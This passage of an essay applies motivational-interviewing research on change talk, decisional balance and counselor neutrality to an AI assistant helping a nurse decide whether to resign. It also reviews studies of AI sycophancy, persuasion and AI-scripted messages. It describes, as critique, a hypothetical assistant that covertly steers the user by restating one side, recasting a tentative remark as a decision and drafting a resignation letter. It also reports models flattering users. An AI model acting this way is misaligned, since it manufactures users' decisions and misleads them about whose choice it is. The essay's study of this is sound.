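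Correlations from counseling sessions can't establish who is influencing whom, since a client who arrives eager to change is also easier to counsel well. Establishing that requires an experiment. In *Chasing change talk*, Glynn and Moyers (2010) had nine clinical psychology graduate students talk with 47 undergraduates who had concerns about their drinking. Within each conversation, the clinicians alternated between two styles. In one, they drew out change talk and responded to it. In the other, they did a functional analysis, a standard way of exploring what leads up to a behavior and what follows from it, and gave change talk no special response.

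Change talk made up a larger share of what the students said when the clinicians were drawing it out. The difference was about 1.2 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. Each student served as his or her own comparison within the same conversation, so the difference can't be due to more motivated students happening to get the evocative style.

That doesn't show that the students became more ready. Some of the effect must come from students answering the question they were asked, because a clinician who asks for reasons to cut down will hear more of them than one who asks about last Friday. Glynn and Moyers compared the students' talk, not their drinking, so their result is compatible with students who left as ambivalent as they arrived. It still makes readiness hard to judge from a transcript, since two transcripts can differ by more than a standard deviation in apparent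 readiness when only the interviewer's style differs.

Counselors can also push talk away from change. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session "checkup" with a confrontational counselor style, the same checkup with a client-centered style, or a waiting list. Across the study, clients cut their drinking by 57% within six weeks and were still drinking less a year later. Those who had the checkup immediately cut their drinking more than those who had to wait. Clients resisted more and engaged less under the confrontational style. At the time, MI's founders still counted sustain talk as a form of resistance.

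This trial was small, with 42 people in three groups, but later correlational findings are consistent with it. In the 36-study analysis, clients voiced somewhat more sustain talk when counselors confronted them, warned them or gave unrequested advice (r = .16). The trained counselors in these trials rarely did these things, so researchers have had few examples to study. An assistant that argued openly for resigning might similarly make Maya defend her job and appear less decided than she was. Her words can overstate or understate how decided she is, depending on how the assistant has been talking to her.

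### Hearing oneself speak

MI's founders thought drawing out change talk should work because, as CASAA describes it, clients convince themselves by hearing themselves argue for change. This idea draws on two theories from social psychology that describe different processes.

According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when what they say or do clashes with what they believe, and they can relieve it by changing the belief. Suppose Maya makes the case for leaving nursing while she is still strongly attached to it. Since she can't take back what she said, she can ease the discomfort by deciding that she was never as attached to the job as she thought.

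Psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory proposes that people learn about their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, much as an observer would. Unlike dissonance, this process doesn't depend on discomfort. Maya is unsure what she wants at first, notices that she has spent an hour listing reasons to go, and concludes that she must want to go. Self-perception fits best when a person's feelings are faint or confused, while dissonance fits better when her words contradict firm feelings. A torn person may have firm feelings on both sides, so either process could apply to her.

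In both cases, it matters that Maya thinks the words are her own. If she thought she had listed reasons to leave only because the assistant kept asking for them, she would learn little about herself from the list, and there would be less of a clash to relieve. So quiet prompting might persuade her more than an open argument, because she would be less likely to notice it.

In a short talk called *Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, Miller attributes a much simpler rival explanation to an imagined skeptic, "Motivated clients get better, and unmotivated clients don't." If so, a client's talk about change only reflects how ready she was when she came in, and getting her to say more of it would not make her more ready.

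Several of the results above fit the skeptic's view. In one study, early sustain talk, which the counselor had had little time to influence, predicted later drug and alcohol use. The frequency of change talk, which counselors can readily raise, does not predict behavior. In the 36-study analysis, counselors whose behavior was more consistent with MI had clients with a higher balance of change talk, at a correlation of .11, and that balance predicted less risky behavior at a correlation of .16. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the counselor's effect on behavior through client talk, which is small, at about .02. Magill and colleagues conclude that more must be happening in sessions than the theory specifies.

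Kuerbis and colleagues, however, found that drinking fell most among people who began a session with little commitment to abstain and grew more committed during it. A thermometer model does not obviously predict that, since these people were not especially ready to change when they arrived. The finding fits the idea that something happened to them while they talked. They may have persuaded themselves or, on Miller and Rose's account, come to a decision that their words then expressed. But the researchers found this pattern after the fact, in 48 people, and it needs a proper test.

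The evidence does not rule out either explanation, and both could be partly true. Each casts doubt on a different step of the inference about Maya. If talk only reflects readiness, any decision she has made could well be her own, but the assistant can't tell from her words whether she has made one, because its own questions have made her sound more ready. If people can talk themselves into things, Maya may have decided by the end of the evening, and the doubt is about step 4, whether the decision is her own.

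### From drinking to resigning

Most of this research is about people with alcohol or drug problems, including 34 of the 40 client groups in the 36-study analysis. The other groups were in studies of topics such as gambling, diet and taking medication. Three-quarters of the groups had not sought treatment. Unlike most of these clients, Maya started her own conversation, but this difference may matter less than it seems, because the balance of change talk predicted outcomes about equally well whether or not people had sought treatment.

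A bigger difference is that cutting down on drinking takes effort every day for months, whereas resigning takes one email. Sustain talk may predict relapse because it describes feelings the client will keep having during those months, such as enjoying drinking and doubting that he can stop. Once Maya has sent her email, her love for her team can no longer keep her from resigning. She might regret leaving, but these researchers measured substance use and similar behavior, so their correlations can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

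The correlations also describe what clients did for themselves. Suppose a developer tests whether an assistant can recognize decided users by counting how many of the users it judged to be decided went on to resign. If the assistant sends the resignation letters, nearly all of those users will have resigned, including the ones it misjudged. The developer would need to know whether they would have sent the letters themselves if the assistant had not.

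Nearly all of the counselors were trained and supervised, so the studies provide limited evidence about poor listeners. Empathy ratings predicted clients' drinking well in Miller's early comparison of therapists, but they did not predict outcomes in the 2018 meta-analysis. Magill and colleagues suspect this is because the therapists in clinical trials are so alike. The average empathy score was 4.3 out of 5, which left few poor listeners to compare with the good ones. An AI assistant that steers clumsily or pushes hard for an answer may fall outside the range anyone has measured.

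The researchers also had no need to ask whose decision it was. A man who stops drinking to please his counselor counts as a success, and so does one who has wanted to stop for years. That is defensible in addiction treatment, because nearly everyone involved agrees that he is better off. There is no such agreement about whether Maya should be a nurse. If she spoke with great conviction, resigned, finished her course and never went back, then by the standards of this research her words would have predicted her behavior correctly, even if one more question about her team would have led her to stay.

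## When a helper may steer and when to stay neutral

Counselors in alcohol clinics have a good reason to favor one outcome. But some clients face choices with no obviously better option, and MI's founders have thought about how to help them without deciding for them.

### A calm manner and a neutral aim

Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, distinguishes equanimity from equipoise. Equanimity is a calm manner in which the counselor doesn't push, argue, or play the expert, and accepts that the client will make the decision. Miller expects this in every session. Equipoise is a deliberate choice not to favor either outcome, which a counselor makes with some clients and not others.

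A gentle counselor can therefore still steer. Maya's assistant restated only her reasons to leave, but she might well have called it neutral because it never argued with her or told her to resign.

Miller also points out that a counselor can only be neutral about a particular choice, so she first has to know what it is. Maya had wondered about working part-time. If the assistant had given equal attention to resigning and staying but ignored that idea, it would have been neutral between two options while steering her away from a third.

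Miller uses a series of example clients to show when he would steer. One wants help deciding whether to have children, and Miller thinks it isn't his business to tip that decision. He is a little more inclined to take a side with an adolescent deciding whether to use condoms. He is clear that he would steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, particularly in an addiction treatment center, where people would expect him to. A drunk driver endangers other people as well as himself, which adds to the case for steering. Miller's last examples are a soldier who plays Russian roulette and a sex offender who is contemplating new victims.

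Miller gives no rule for sorting these clients, but his examples count against some simple ones. High stakes alone can't justify steering, because few choices are as momentous and irreversible as having a child. Danger to others isn't necessary, because the soldier is pointing the gun at himself. All the examples seem to fit a rule that a helper may steer when one outcome would be worse on nearly any set of values the client might hold, and should otherwise stay neutral. People live well with children and without them, but it is hard to imagine anyone being better off for playing Russian roulette. By that standard, Maya's choice is close to the one about children.

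Miller also uses a test from Terri Moyers, who ran the change-talk experiment with Glynn. In her "waitress test," the counselor imagines a waitress who works on her feet ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay the counselor's salary. The question is whether she would be okay with the counselor having no opinion about this client's choice. She would surely object to neutrality with the drunk driver, but she probably wouldn't mind it with Maya.

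The test works well for identifying a counselor who hides behind neutrality, but it is less reliable for deciding when steering is legitimate, because the waitress's judgment reflects her opinions as well as her common sense. If she thinks every married couple should have children, she may want the counselor to say so, but Miller would still stay neutral.

### Favoring a side without noticing

A counselor who chooses to be neutral may still steer the client. Carl Rogers founded client-centered therapy, in which the client sets the direction and the counselor offers unconditional acceptance. In 1966 the researcher Truax published an analysis of transcripts of Rogers's sessions. According to Miller, Truax found that Rogers reinforced some kinds of client statements more than others, although Rogers was unaware of it and denied it.

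If Rogers could do this, good intentions are not much protection. Miller advises counselors to watch what they choose to ask about, ask the client to elaborate on, affirm, reflect back and summarize. A counselor in equipoise tries to give both sides equal attention in each of these choices.

Anyone with a transcript can partly check whether an assistant stayed neutral. In Maya's conversation, they could count how many of her reasons for leaving the assistant restated, and how many of her reasons for staying. Equal counts wouldn't prove neutrality, since the assistant could restate one side warmly and the other flatly, but very unequal counts would be a warning that it may have steered her.

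### Weighing both sides on paper

The tool that Miller recommends for equipoise is decisional balance, a procedure that explores the reasons for and against a choice with equal attention. Benjamin Franklin described an early version in 1772, in a letter to Joseph Priestley, who had asked him for advice about a difficult decision. Franklin thought such decisions were hard because the reasons on both sides are "not present to the mind at the same time." First one set comes to mind and then the other, as with the woman who decides to resign on Monday and to stay on Tuesday. His method has five steps:

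1. Divide half a sheet of paper into two columns, one headed Pro and the other Con.
2. For three or four days, jot down reasons in each column as they occur to you.
3. Estimate how much each reason weighs, and strike out reasons that cancel. One pro might cancel one con, or two cons that together weigh as much.
4. See which column has something left in it.
5. Wait another day or two, and then decide if nothing important has come up.

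Suppose Maya lists two pros of leaving, the night shifts and her wish for work she can still do at sixty, and two cons, her team and the gap in pay. If the night shifts matter as much to her as the team and the pay together, she strikes out all three, and the remaining pro favors leaving. If the night shifts matter only as much as the team, and her wish as much as the pay, she strikes out everything and the method favors neither choice. Maya sets all the weights herself, and Franklin never told Priestley what to choose. The method also takes most of a week, whereas Maya's conversation took an evening.

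In 1977 the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann published *Decision Making*, which made this into a formal counseling procedure. Their grid had 16 cells. For each of two options, the client considered the practical gains and losses for herself and for other people, and did the same for gains and losses that touched her feelings or values. Maya's pay would go in a practical cell, and her sense of whether she was letting her team down would go in a cell for feelings or values. The counselor stayed neutral, and the procedure was meant to spare people regret by having them look at everything before they chose. Later researchers reduced the grid to four cells, for the advantages and disadvantages of changing and of staying the same.

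### What the exercise does to commitment

Some clinicians later used decisional balance to get people to change, which Janis and Mann had not intended, and it mostly didn't work. Miller and Gary Rose looked for every outcome study of the exercise. Miller (2013) reports in *Confessions of a Recovering Trainer / What about Decisional Balance?* that in people who had not yet decided to change, it either did nothing or reduced their commitment.

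*Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, a 2014 review, describes two of the trials, both with American college students. In one, Collins and Carey randomly assigned 131 students with alcohol-related problems to a 30-minute decisional balance discussion, a written version of it, or an assessment alone. The groups' drinking did not differ two weeks or six months later.

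Carey and colleagues then tried adding the decisional balance exercise to MI in a 2006 trial with 509 heavy-drinking students. After a month, students who had received basic MI had improved on every drinking measure compared with students who had only completed an assessment, but those whose MI included the exercise had not. The researchers suspected that the exercise reminded students of what they enjoyed about drinking.

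LaBrie and colleagues found one partial exception. Students went through the pros and cons of drinking, and then an interviewer asked them to say more about their most important reasons for drinking less. They drank less afterward, but their condom use, which the exercise had not covered, stayed the same. The one-sided request at the end probably caused most of the reduction in drinking.

The pattern also appears in ordinary MI sessions, where counselors explore ambivalence to different degrees. In *Therapist effects on client drinking across four motivational interviewing sessions*, Magill, Stout and Apodaca (2012) found that clients in Project MATCH, a large trial of alcohol treatments, did better when therapists put more emphasis on commitment to change. In their fuller 2013 analysis, a stronger focus on ambivalence was associated with heavier drinking among outpatients, and also among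 people who had just left residential treatment and had not yet decided to change. These are correlations, and therapists may dwell on ambivalence because a client has a lot of it. A randomized trial in New Zealand provides stronger evidence. After six months, heavy drinking was less frequent among people with alcohol dependence who had received MI than among those whose counselor had listened without favoring any direction. The neutral listening did no better than the usual treatment.

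All of these researchers wanted their clients to drink less, so they could treat lower commitment to change as a bad result. Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) studied a situation closer to Maya's in *Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment*. They let people name their own goals, and more than half of the goals in the first two of their four studies concerned careers.

In the first study, 58 students named either a goal they were undecided about, such as switching majors, or one they had already decided to pursue. They rated their commitment to it, listed the good and bad consequences of pursuing it and of not pursuing it, and rated their commitment again. On a 7-point scale, commitment fell from 5.7 to 5.2 among the undecided students and rose from 6.1 to 6.6 among the decided students.

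A second study, with 118 students, repeated the result and suggested a reason for it. The students also estimated how likely each consequence was. Both groups put the drawbacks of pursuing their goal at about 65%, but the decided students put the benefits at 80% on average, compared with 64% among the undecided. Nenkov and Gollwitzer concluded that people who have decided use the exercise to defend their decision, listing both benefits and drawbacks as instructed but judging the benefits more likely.

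The other two studies measured behavior. In one, adults either chose between two concentration tasks, which were secretly identical, or held off choosing. After listing pros and cons, those who had chosen worked on very hard anagrams for about 15 minutes on average, and the others for about 5. In the last study, 28% of the decided students later visited a website to help with their goal, compared with 9% of the undecided students. But the decided students were thinking about time management and the undecided about creativity, so the difference in goals may explain part of that gap.

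None of the four studies included a group that skipped the exercise, so they can't show how much commitment would have changed just from thinking about the goal and answering the same questions twice. Self-justification, the proposed explanation, is also less certain than the result. In *The effects of pre-intervention mindset induction on a brief intervention*, a 2020 pilot trial, some university students planned how to carry out a decision unrelated to alcohol before an alcohol session that included a decisional balance. Their drinking fell, although they had made no decision about drinking to defend. The researchers did not measure commitment, so the trial doesn't contradict Nenkov and Gollwitzer, but it suggests that something besides self-justification can be involved.

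If Maya feels committed to leaving only because she has forgotten about her team and her pay, remembering them should weaken her commitment. That would be a failure in an alcohol trial, but for her it would correct a mistake. The exercise might also leave her as torn as before, with another month of night shifts ahead. Miller concedes that there is "curiously little experimental evidence" that decisional balance helps people choose or reduces their regret, so the main argument for using it on an open question is that it is fair.

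Asking for pros and cons has a different drawback with people who have already made up their minds. Suppose Maya decided last week and hasn't said so. If the assistant asks, she may list both, play down the cons and finish more committed than she started. The transcript would then look like careful weighing, even though she was only justifying a decision she had already made.

### Two kinds of genetic counseling

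Genetic counselors routinely have to choose between steering patients and staying neutral. They have traditionally stayed neutral about whether a patient should have a test, avoiding remarks such as "You should definitely get this test." In *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling*, Resnicow, Delacroix and colleagues (2022) argue that neutrality is right for some tests but too cautious for others.

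Resnicow and colleagues would have counselors persuade when a test, such as one for inherited high cholesterol, has a reasonable chance of finding something that would substantially change a patient's care, and good evidence shows that the change helps. They recommend equipoise when the benefit depends on what the patient values, as with a test for Huntington's disease, whose result would not change treatment. The same test can fall into either group. Prenatal testing is a matter of preference in a healthy pregnancy, but if the fetus has several anomalies, the result can affect where the mother should give birth. In gray areas like these, where the benefit is partly subjective, they think the counselor should generally stay neutral.

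To use MI neutrally, a counselor keeps the open questions, reflections, affirmations and summaries but stops trying to draw out change talk, and may add a chart of pros and cons. On the importance ruler, for example, a client rates how important a change is to her from 0 to 10. An MI counselor who wants to encourage the change asks, "Why not a lower number?", because any answer is a reason to change. A neutral counselor also asks why the number isn't higher. If Maya rated leaving at 6, asking why not 3 would bring up her night shifts, and asking why not 9 would bring up her team and her pay.

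Success also means something different, because the counselor is aiming for a good decision rather than a particular change. A good decision is one that the patient had enough time, information, input and freedom to make, and that she is satisfied with. Miller and Rollnick provisionally thought that this is no longer MI. Miller adds that the label matters much less than what the counselor ought to do.

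Resnicow and colleagues distinguish acting autonomously from acting independently. A patient who freely chooses to rely on her counselor's advice is depending on someone else, but she is still acting autonomously. They think a counselor may give a clear recommendation when a patient asks what to do, provided the patient knows that the decision is hers and that the counselor won't abandon her if she declines. They warn that advice given too early can lead a patient to agree without meaning it.

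Their framework is a proposal, and they did not test it on patients, but it shows that neutrality can be an active method with its own techniques.

### Whether an AI should be neutral by default

A general-purpose assistant takes up personal decisions of every kind, usually with no clinic or agreed goal behind it. The case for making equipoise its default on choices like Maya's has five premises:

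1. Whether Maya should resign depends mostly on what she values.
2. Nobody has given the assistant a legitimate reason to prefer one outcome.
3. Unless it deliberately attends to both sides, it may favor one without her noticing.
4. Favoring one side can change what she decides.
5. Neutrality is likely to cost her less than steering would.

Premise 1 holds for Maya as far as anyone can tell from her conversation. It would fail if some fact settled the matter regardless of her values, for instance if the course she had in mind didn't qualify her for the new career. The assistant should tell her such facts even though they favor one side. Equipoise means that the helper doesn't favor either outcome, and it doesn't require the helper to withhold bad news or invent reasons so that both sides have the same number.

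Premise 2 depends on who is providing the assistant. If Maya had signed up with a career-change service and told it she wanted help getting out of nursing, she would have supplied the goal herself. If a hospital gave its nurses an assistant designed to keep them from quitting, the reason to favor one outcome would be the hospital's. Unless Maya has taken on a goal, the assistant should no more tip her decision than Miller should tip the decision of the client who is unsure about wanting children.

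The evidence for premise 3 in this literature comes from human counselors, so applying it to an AI is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. An assistant also has to choose which remarks to restate and which questions to ask, and nothing keeps those choices balanced unless someone designs it that way. The effects could also be wider, because a widely used model that favored leaving jobs might do so in thousands of conversations, whereas Rogers's preferences affected only his own clients.

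Premise 4 is less certain. Counselors can clearly change what people say, but researchers have had a harder time showing that this changes what people do. The argument holds even if the effect is small, because a small push is enough to sway someone who is almost evenly divided, and those are the people most likely to ask for help.

Premise 5 is the most open to challenge, because a balanced conversation may leave Maya less committed, and nobody has shown that it would help her choose. Still, if she is undecided tonight, she can resign next week, whereas if the assistant steers her wrongly and then sends the letter, she may lose a job she would have kept. Waiting does more harm when there is a deadline. If enrollment closes on Friday, a conversation that leaves her undecided until Saturday has the same effect as a decision not to enroll. In that case, the assistant should mention the deadline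 but still leave the choice to her.

With that qualification, the premises support equipoise as a default, but not as a rule for every conversation. If Maya asks the assistant what it thinks, it can tell her, as a genetic counselor can, but that doesn't make it acceptable to restate only one side for the rest of the evening. If she has already decided and wants help with her notice period, the assistant should help her plan, because going over the pros and cons again would probably only prompt her to justify herself.

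### People facing serious harm

One objection to this default is that it fails the people who most need a helper to take a side. A general-purpose assistant talks to people who are thinking of stopping a drug that keeps them alive, going back to a violent partner or ending their own lives. A list of pros and cons would be a terrible response to any of them. They may not have told the assistant that they are in danger, and it has only their words to go on, whereas a counselor can also see them.

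The argument for neutrality does not apply to these people, because premise 1 is false of them. Miller would steer the man with the needle and the soldier with the gun, and he would do it with equanimity. Suicide prevention works in a similar way. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, a 2022 trial of training a helpline's counselors in MI, describes people as having conflicting thoughts and feelings even about ending their own lives. The counselors take care not to pressure visitors, but they are plainly not indifferent to what visitors decide.

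This answers the objection in principle, but the assistant still has to recognize the danger. A default of equipoise is safe only if the assistant also looks for signs that a choice is out of the ordinary, and asks when it sees one. Suppose Maya says night shifts are wearing her out. She may just be tired of them, or she may be depressed and giving up one thing after another. Asking her directly how she has been doing would help her more than another list of pros and cons.

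A broad enough idea of harm would also leave almost no room for the default of staying neutral. Leaving a steady job is risky, and a cautious assistant could end up trying to protect Maya from every choice that might cost her money. The standard that fits Miller's clients is stricter and allows steering only when one outcome would be worse on nearly any set of values. An assistant should stay neutral when a woman asks it to cancel a medical appointment because she no longer wants breast reconstruction after cancer surgery, which Resnicow and colleagues class as a matter of values and preferences. But if a man with diabetes asks it to cancel an appointment because he is sick of needles and is giving up insulin, it should tell him plainly that stopping could kill him and try to get him to talk to his doctor that day.

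## How an AI conversation can create a commitment

When an assistant tells a man with diabetes that stopping insulin could kill him, he can see that it is trying to change his mind. Influence can be much harder to see in a conversation like Maya's. If she ends the evening committed to resigning mainly because of how the assistant conducted the conversation, rather than for her own reasons, her commitment is manufactured. This can happen without anyone intending it, and in a transcript she might sound just like someone who had made up her own mind.

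### Influence and reasons

The word "mainly" makes this a matter of degree. Suppose Maya could repeat the evening 100 times with the one-sided assistant and 100 times with a balanced one that asked about her team as often as about her night shifts. If she committed to resigning 90 times with the first and 85 times with the second, her commitment would be mostly her own. If the figures were 90 and 30, at least 60 of the 90 commitments would depend on how the assistant behaved. Experiments can show how often a conversation changes the outcome, but they can't identify the people whose decisions it changed.

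A commitment can depend on a conversation without being manufactured. If the assistant tells Maya about a local program that pays nurses while they retrain, she may resign because of what she learned, but the persuasion is honest because she can check and weigh that fact herself. People do respond to the quality of the reasons an AI system gives. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly.

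One way to tell honest persuasion from hidden steering is to ask whether the influence would still work if the assistant described it. The retraining program would be just as good an option if the assistant pointed out that it had told Maya about it, but she would probably want to go back over her reasons for staying if it said it had repeated only her reasons for leaving.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a political persuasion experiment that comes close to this test. Before the chat, some participants saw a card disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, along with its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues. But people may discount even a good argument when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so an influence that weakens when disclosed was not necessarily dishonest.

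Manufacturing a commitment is harder to distinguish from helping someone find her own reasons, because an assistant can do either using only things she has said. Maya wants work she can still do at sixty. If the assistant draws out both that wish and her attachment to her team, she gets a fuller view of what she wants. If it draws out only the wish, every reason in the conversation is still hers, but the assistant has chosen which ones she spends the evening thinking about.

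### Agreement and praise

An assistant may reflect and praise one side of a user's ambivalence simply because the assistant is built to be agreeable. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what a user says. For example, if a user says she thinks she did something wrong, a model that tells her she did what was right for her contradicts her words and gives her the answer she hoped to hear.

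Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Much of the human advice in that comparison came from Reddit, where people like to argue. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) raised this problem in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* and avoided it by having ordinary people advise each other in live text chats. The AI adviser still affirmed what the person was inclined to do more often than human advisers did, in 87% of conversations compared with 47%. Neither kind of adviser challenged people outright more than about 3% of the time.

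To test how affirmation affects people, Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or one designed not to be. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or how that person might see things, which may explain part of the effect.

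Maya's team and her pay dropped out of her conversation in much the same way. The experiment measured intentions, not actions, and it had no group that thought about the conflict without an AI model. So it shows that a sycophantic model leaves people surer of themselves than a less agreeable one does, but it doesn't show that they would have been better off with no model.

### Putting words in the user's mouth

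Suppose the assistant tells Maya, "You've given that hospital enough." She never said so, but it sounds like something she might think, and she may adopt it as one of her reasons for leaving. Or suppose she writes, "I guess I should just do it," and the assistant replies, "So you've decided to leave." The assistant has restated a tentative remark as a decision. One might expect Maya to object if she didn't mean that.

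Research on choice blindness suggests that she might not. Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose between photographs of two faces, and the experimenters secretly switched the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and that many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

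Wu adapted the method to written text. Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one. Four times per person, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the other answer and praised it as "specific and accurate."

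Accepting a swapped choice can also affect what people want afterward. Wu describes earlier studies in which people's later choices between faces followed the manipulated preference. In others, secretly reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. If this carries over, Maya might become more inclined to resign just by accepting and explaining the assistant's summary, as self-perception theory would predict.

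There are good reasons to doubt that the rate would be anywhere near 91% for life decisions. Wu's participants had no stake in the answers and couldn't see the two side by side on the justification page. People catch more manipulations on subjects they care about. In the studies of moral attitudes that Wu cites, they caught between a third and a half. Maya would surely notice if the assistant told her she had decided to join the navy.

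People may also notice a change without objecting to it. In Wu's study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had not flagged any swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. Maya might likewise see that "So you've decided" goes too far but let it pass because it is late or correcting it seems fussy. She would then know her own mind, but the assistant would be wrong to treat her silence as agreement.

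Ambivalence may make a false summary harder to notice. In the face experiments, the swapped photograph was one the person had just rejected. Maya has rejected neither option and partly wants to leave, so a summary saying she has chosen to leave would sound half right. No one appears to have tested this with people torn about a decision in their own lives.

### Writing the message for her

Maya's assistant has also drafted her resignation letter, which says she is resigning and gives a date. That is far more definite than anything she typed. If she approves the letter because it reads well, it will express a commitment she has not made anywhere else.

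In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for problems like this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. One measure, "action distortion potential," applies when a user largely leaves the AI to handle actions that depend on the user's values. They measured only the potential for distortion because a transcript rarely reveals a user's values. It arose most often through complete scripting, in which Claude wrote messages or plans that users seemed to adopt unchanged. Most of these concerned personal relationships, and careers were the next most common subject.

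Severe action distortion potential occurred in about 1 in 6,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. The severe category is for people who hand over many decisions in different parts of their lives, so Maya's single letter would be moderate at most. The moderate category covered about 1 in 113 conversations. Many people who ask for help with a difficult message get just the help they wanted, so this figure is not the share of users who sent something they didn't mean.

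A much smaller share of conversations, 0.018% or about 1 in 5,600, showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. These users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because people who later regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

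Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted action received a larger share of thumbs up ratings from users than the average conversation, while those with signs that the user had taken such an action received a smaller share. The drop suggests that approval can turn to regret, though part of it is built into the measure, because the researchers counted expressions of regret as a sign that the user had acted. The high ratings beforehand are more informative. If Maya says she is delighted with the letter, that is poor evidence that she will still be glad of it after it is sent.

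Such ratings also matter because AI companies use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which of several responses people would prefer, on 360 invented conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not reduce how often the assistant took over, or increase it much.

Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for the scripts and that Claude was not pushing them in a particular direction. This is a reason not to assume that every scripted message expresses a commitment Claude created. Someone who has decided to leave her partner but can't find the words may welcome a draft. The danger is greater if she asks for one before deciding, because she can easily send a finished message without making the decision.

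### How often people act on what an AI tells them

This matters because people often follow chatbots' advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them had a 20-minute conversation about their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. A control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice.

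The figure was 65% among people who talked about careers. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested, and people reported following higher-stakes advice about as often as lower-stakes advice.

The advice did not seem to make people better off. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups' well-being was about the same.

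These figures don't show that GPT-4o changed three-quarters of people's decisions. Participants reported their own behavior, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In the hobby group, 60% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so a good deal of the 75% may reflect how readily people say yes to that question. The study also didn't record what people were already planning to do, so a woman who was going to update her résumé anyway counts as having followed the chatbot's advice to update it.

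*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of influence on behavior. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the persuasive ones raised the share of people who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other.

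The models that changed people's opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it produced the fewest additional signatures. Helping people plan how they would act, or leading them from small commitments to larger ones, produced more. The conversations increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, and changed opinions mostly among those who didn't.

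This matters for Maya because part of her already supports leaving. A conversation might get her to act without changing what she thinks of nursing, her team or her chances elsewhere. But signing a petition requires almost no effort or sacrifice, and the AI models in these experiments were instructed to persuade, while Maya's assistant was not.

### Experiments in which AI advice did not entrench people

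Several findings suggest the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 Americans a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money, or whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided on their own or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that behaved much like ordinary consumer chatbots.

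The chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported what the person was already inclined to do, and it tended to agree and flatter in all 30 tasks. Yet people who talked to it ended up less attached to their initial leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made final choices about one standard deviation apart (a measure of how much choices vary from person to person). Talking to the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

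Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push the two groups further apart.

This is probably because even a flattering adviser brings up things a person has overlooked. If 62% of the chatbot's considerations supported someone's leaning, the other 38% did not, and those were probably less familiar to her. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the chatbot also made smaller errors.

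Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more sycophantic version, which was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. It raised supporting considerations 77% of the time. The narrowing effect nearly vanished with this version, leaving people's choices about as far apart as if they had talked to no one. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, which seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer sycophantic responses. This may be because people like some agreement but tire of too much.

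Maier and colleagues also found little effect on what people did. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The average pledge was £26 among people who decided after a conversation with ChatGPT, £28 among those who talked with another participant, and £30 among those who decided alone. The differences were not statistically significant.

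Participants found the AI adviser more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their pledges did not reflect this. The more an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was. People may therefore be least likely to suspect an assistant of steering them when it does so by agreeing with them.

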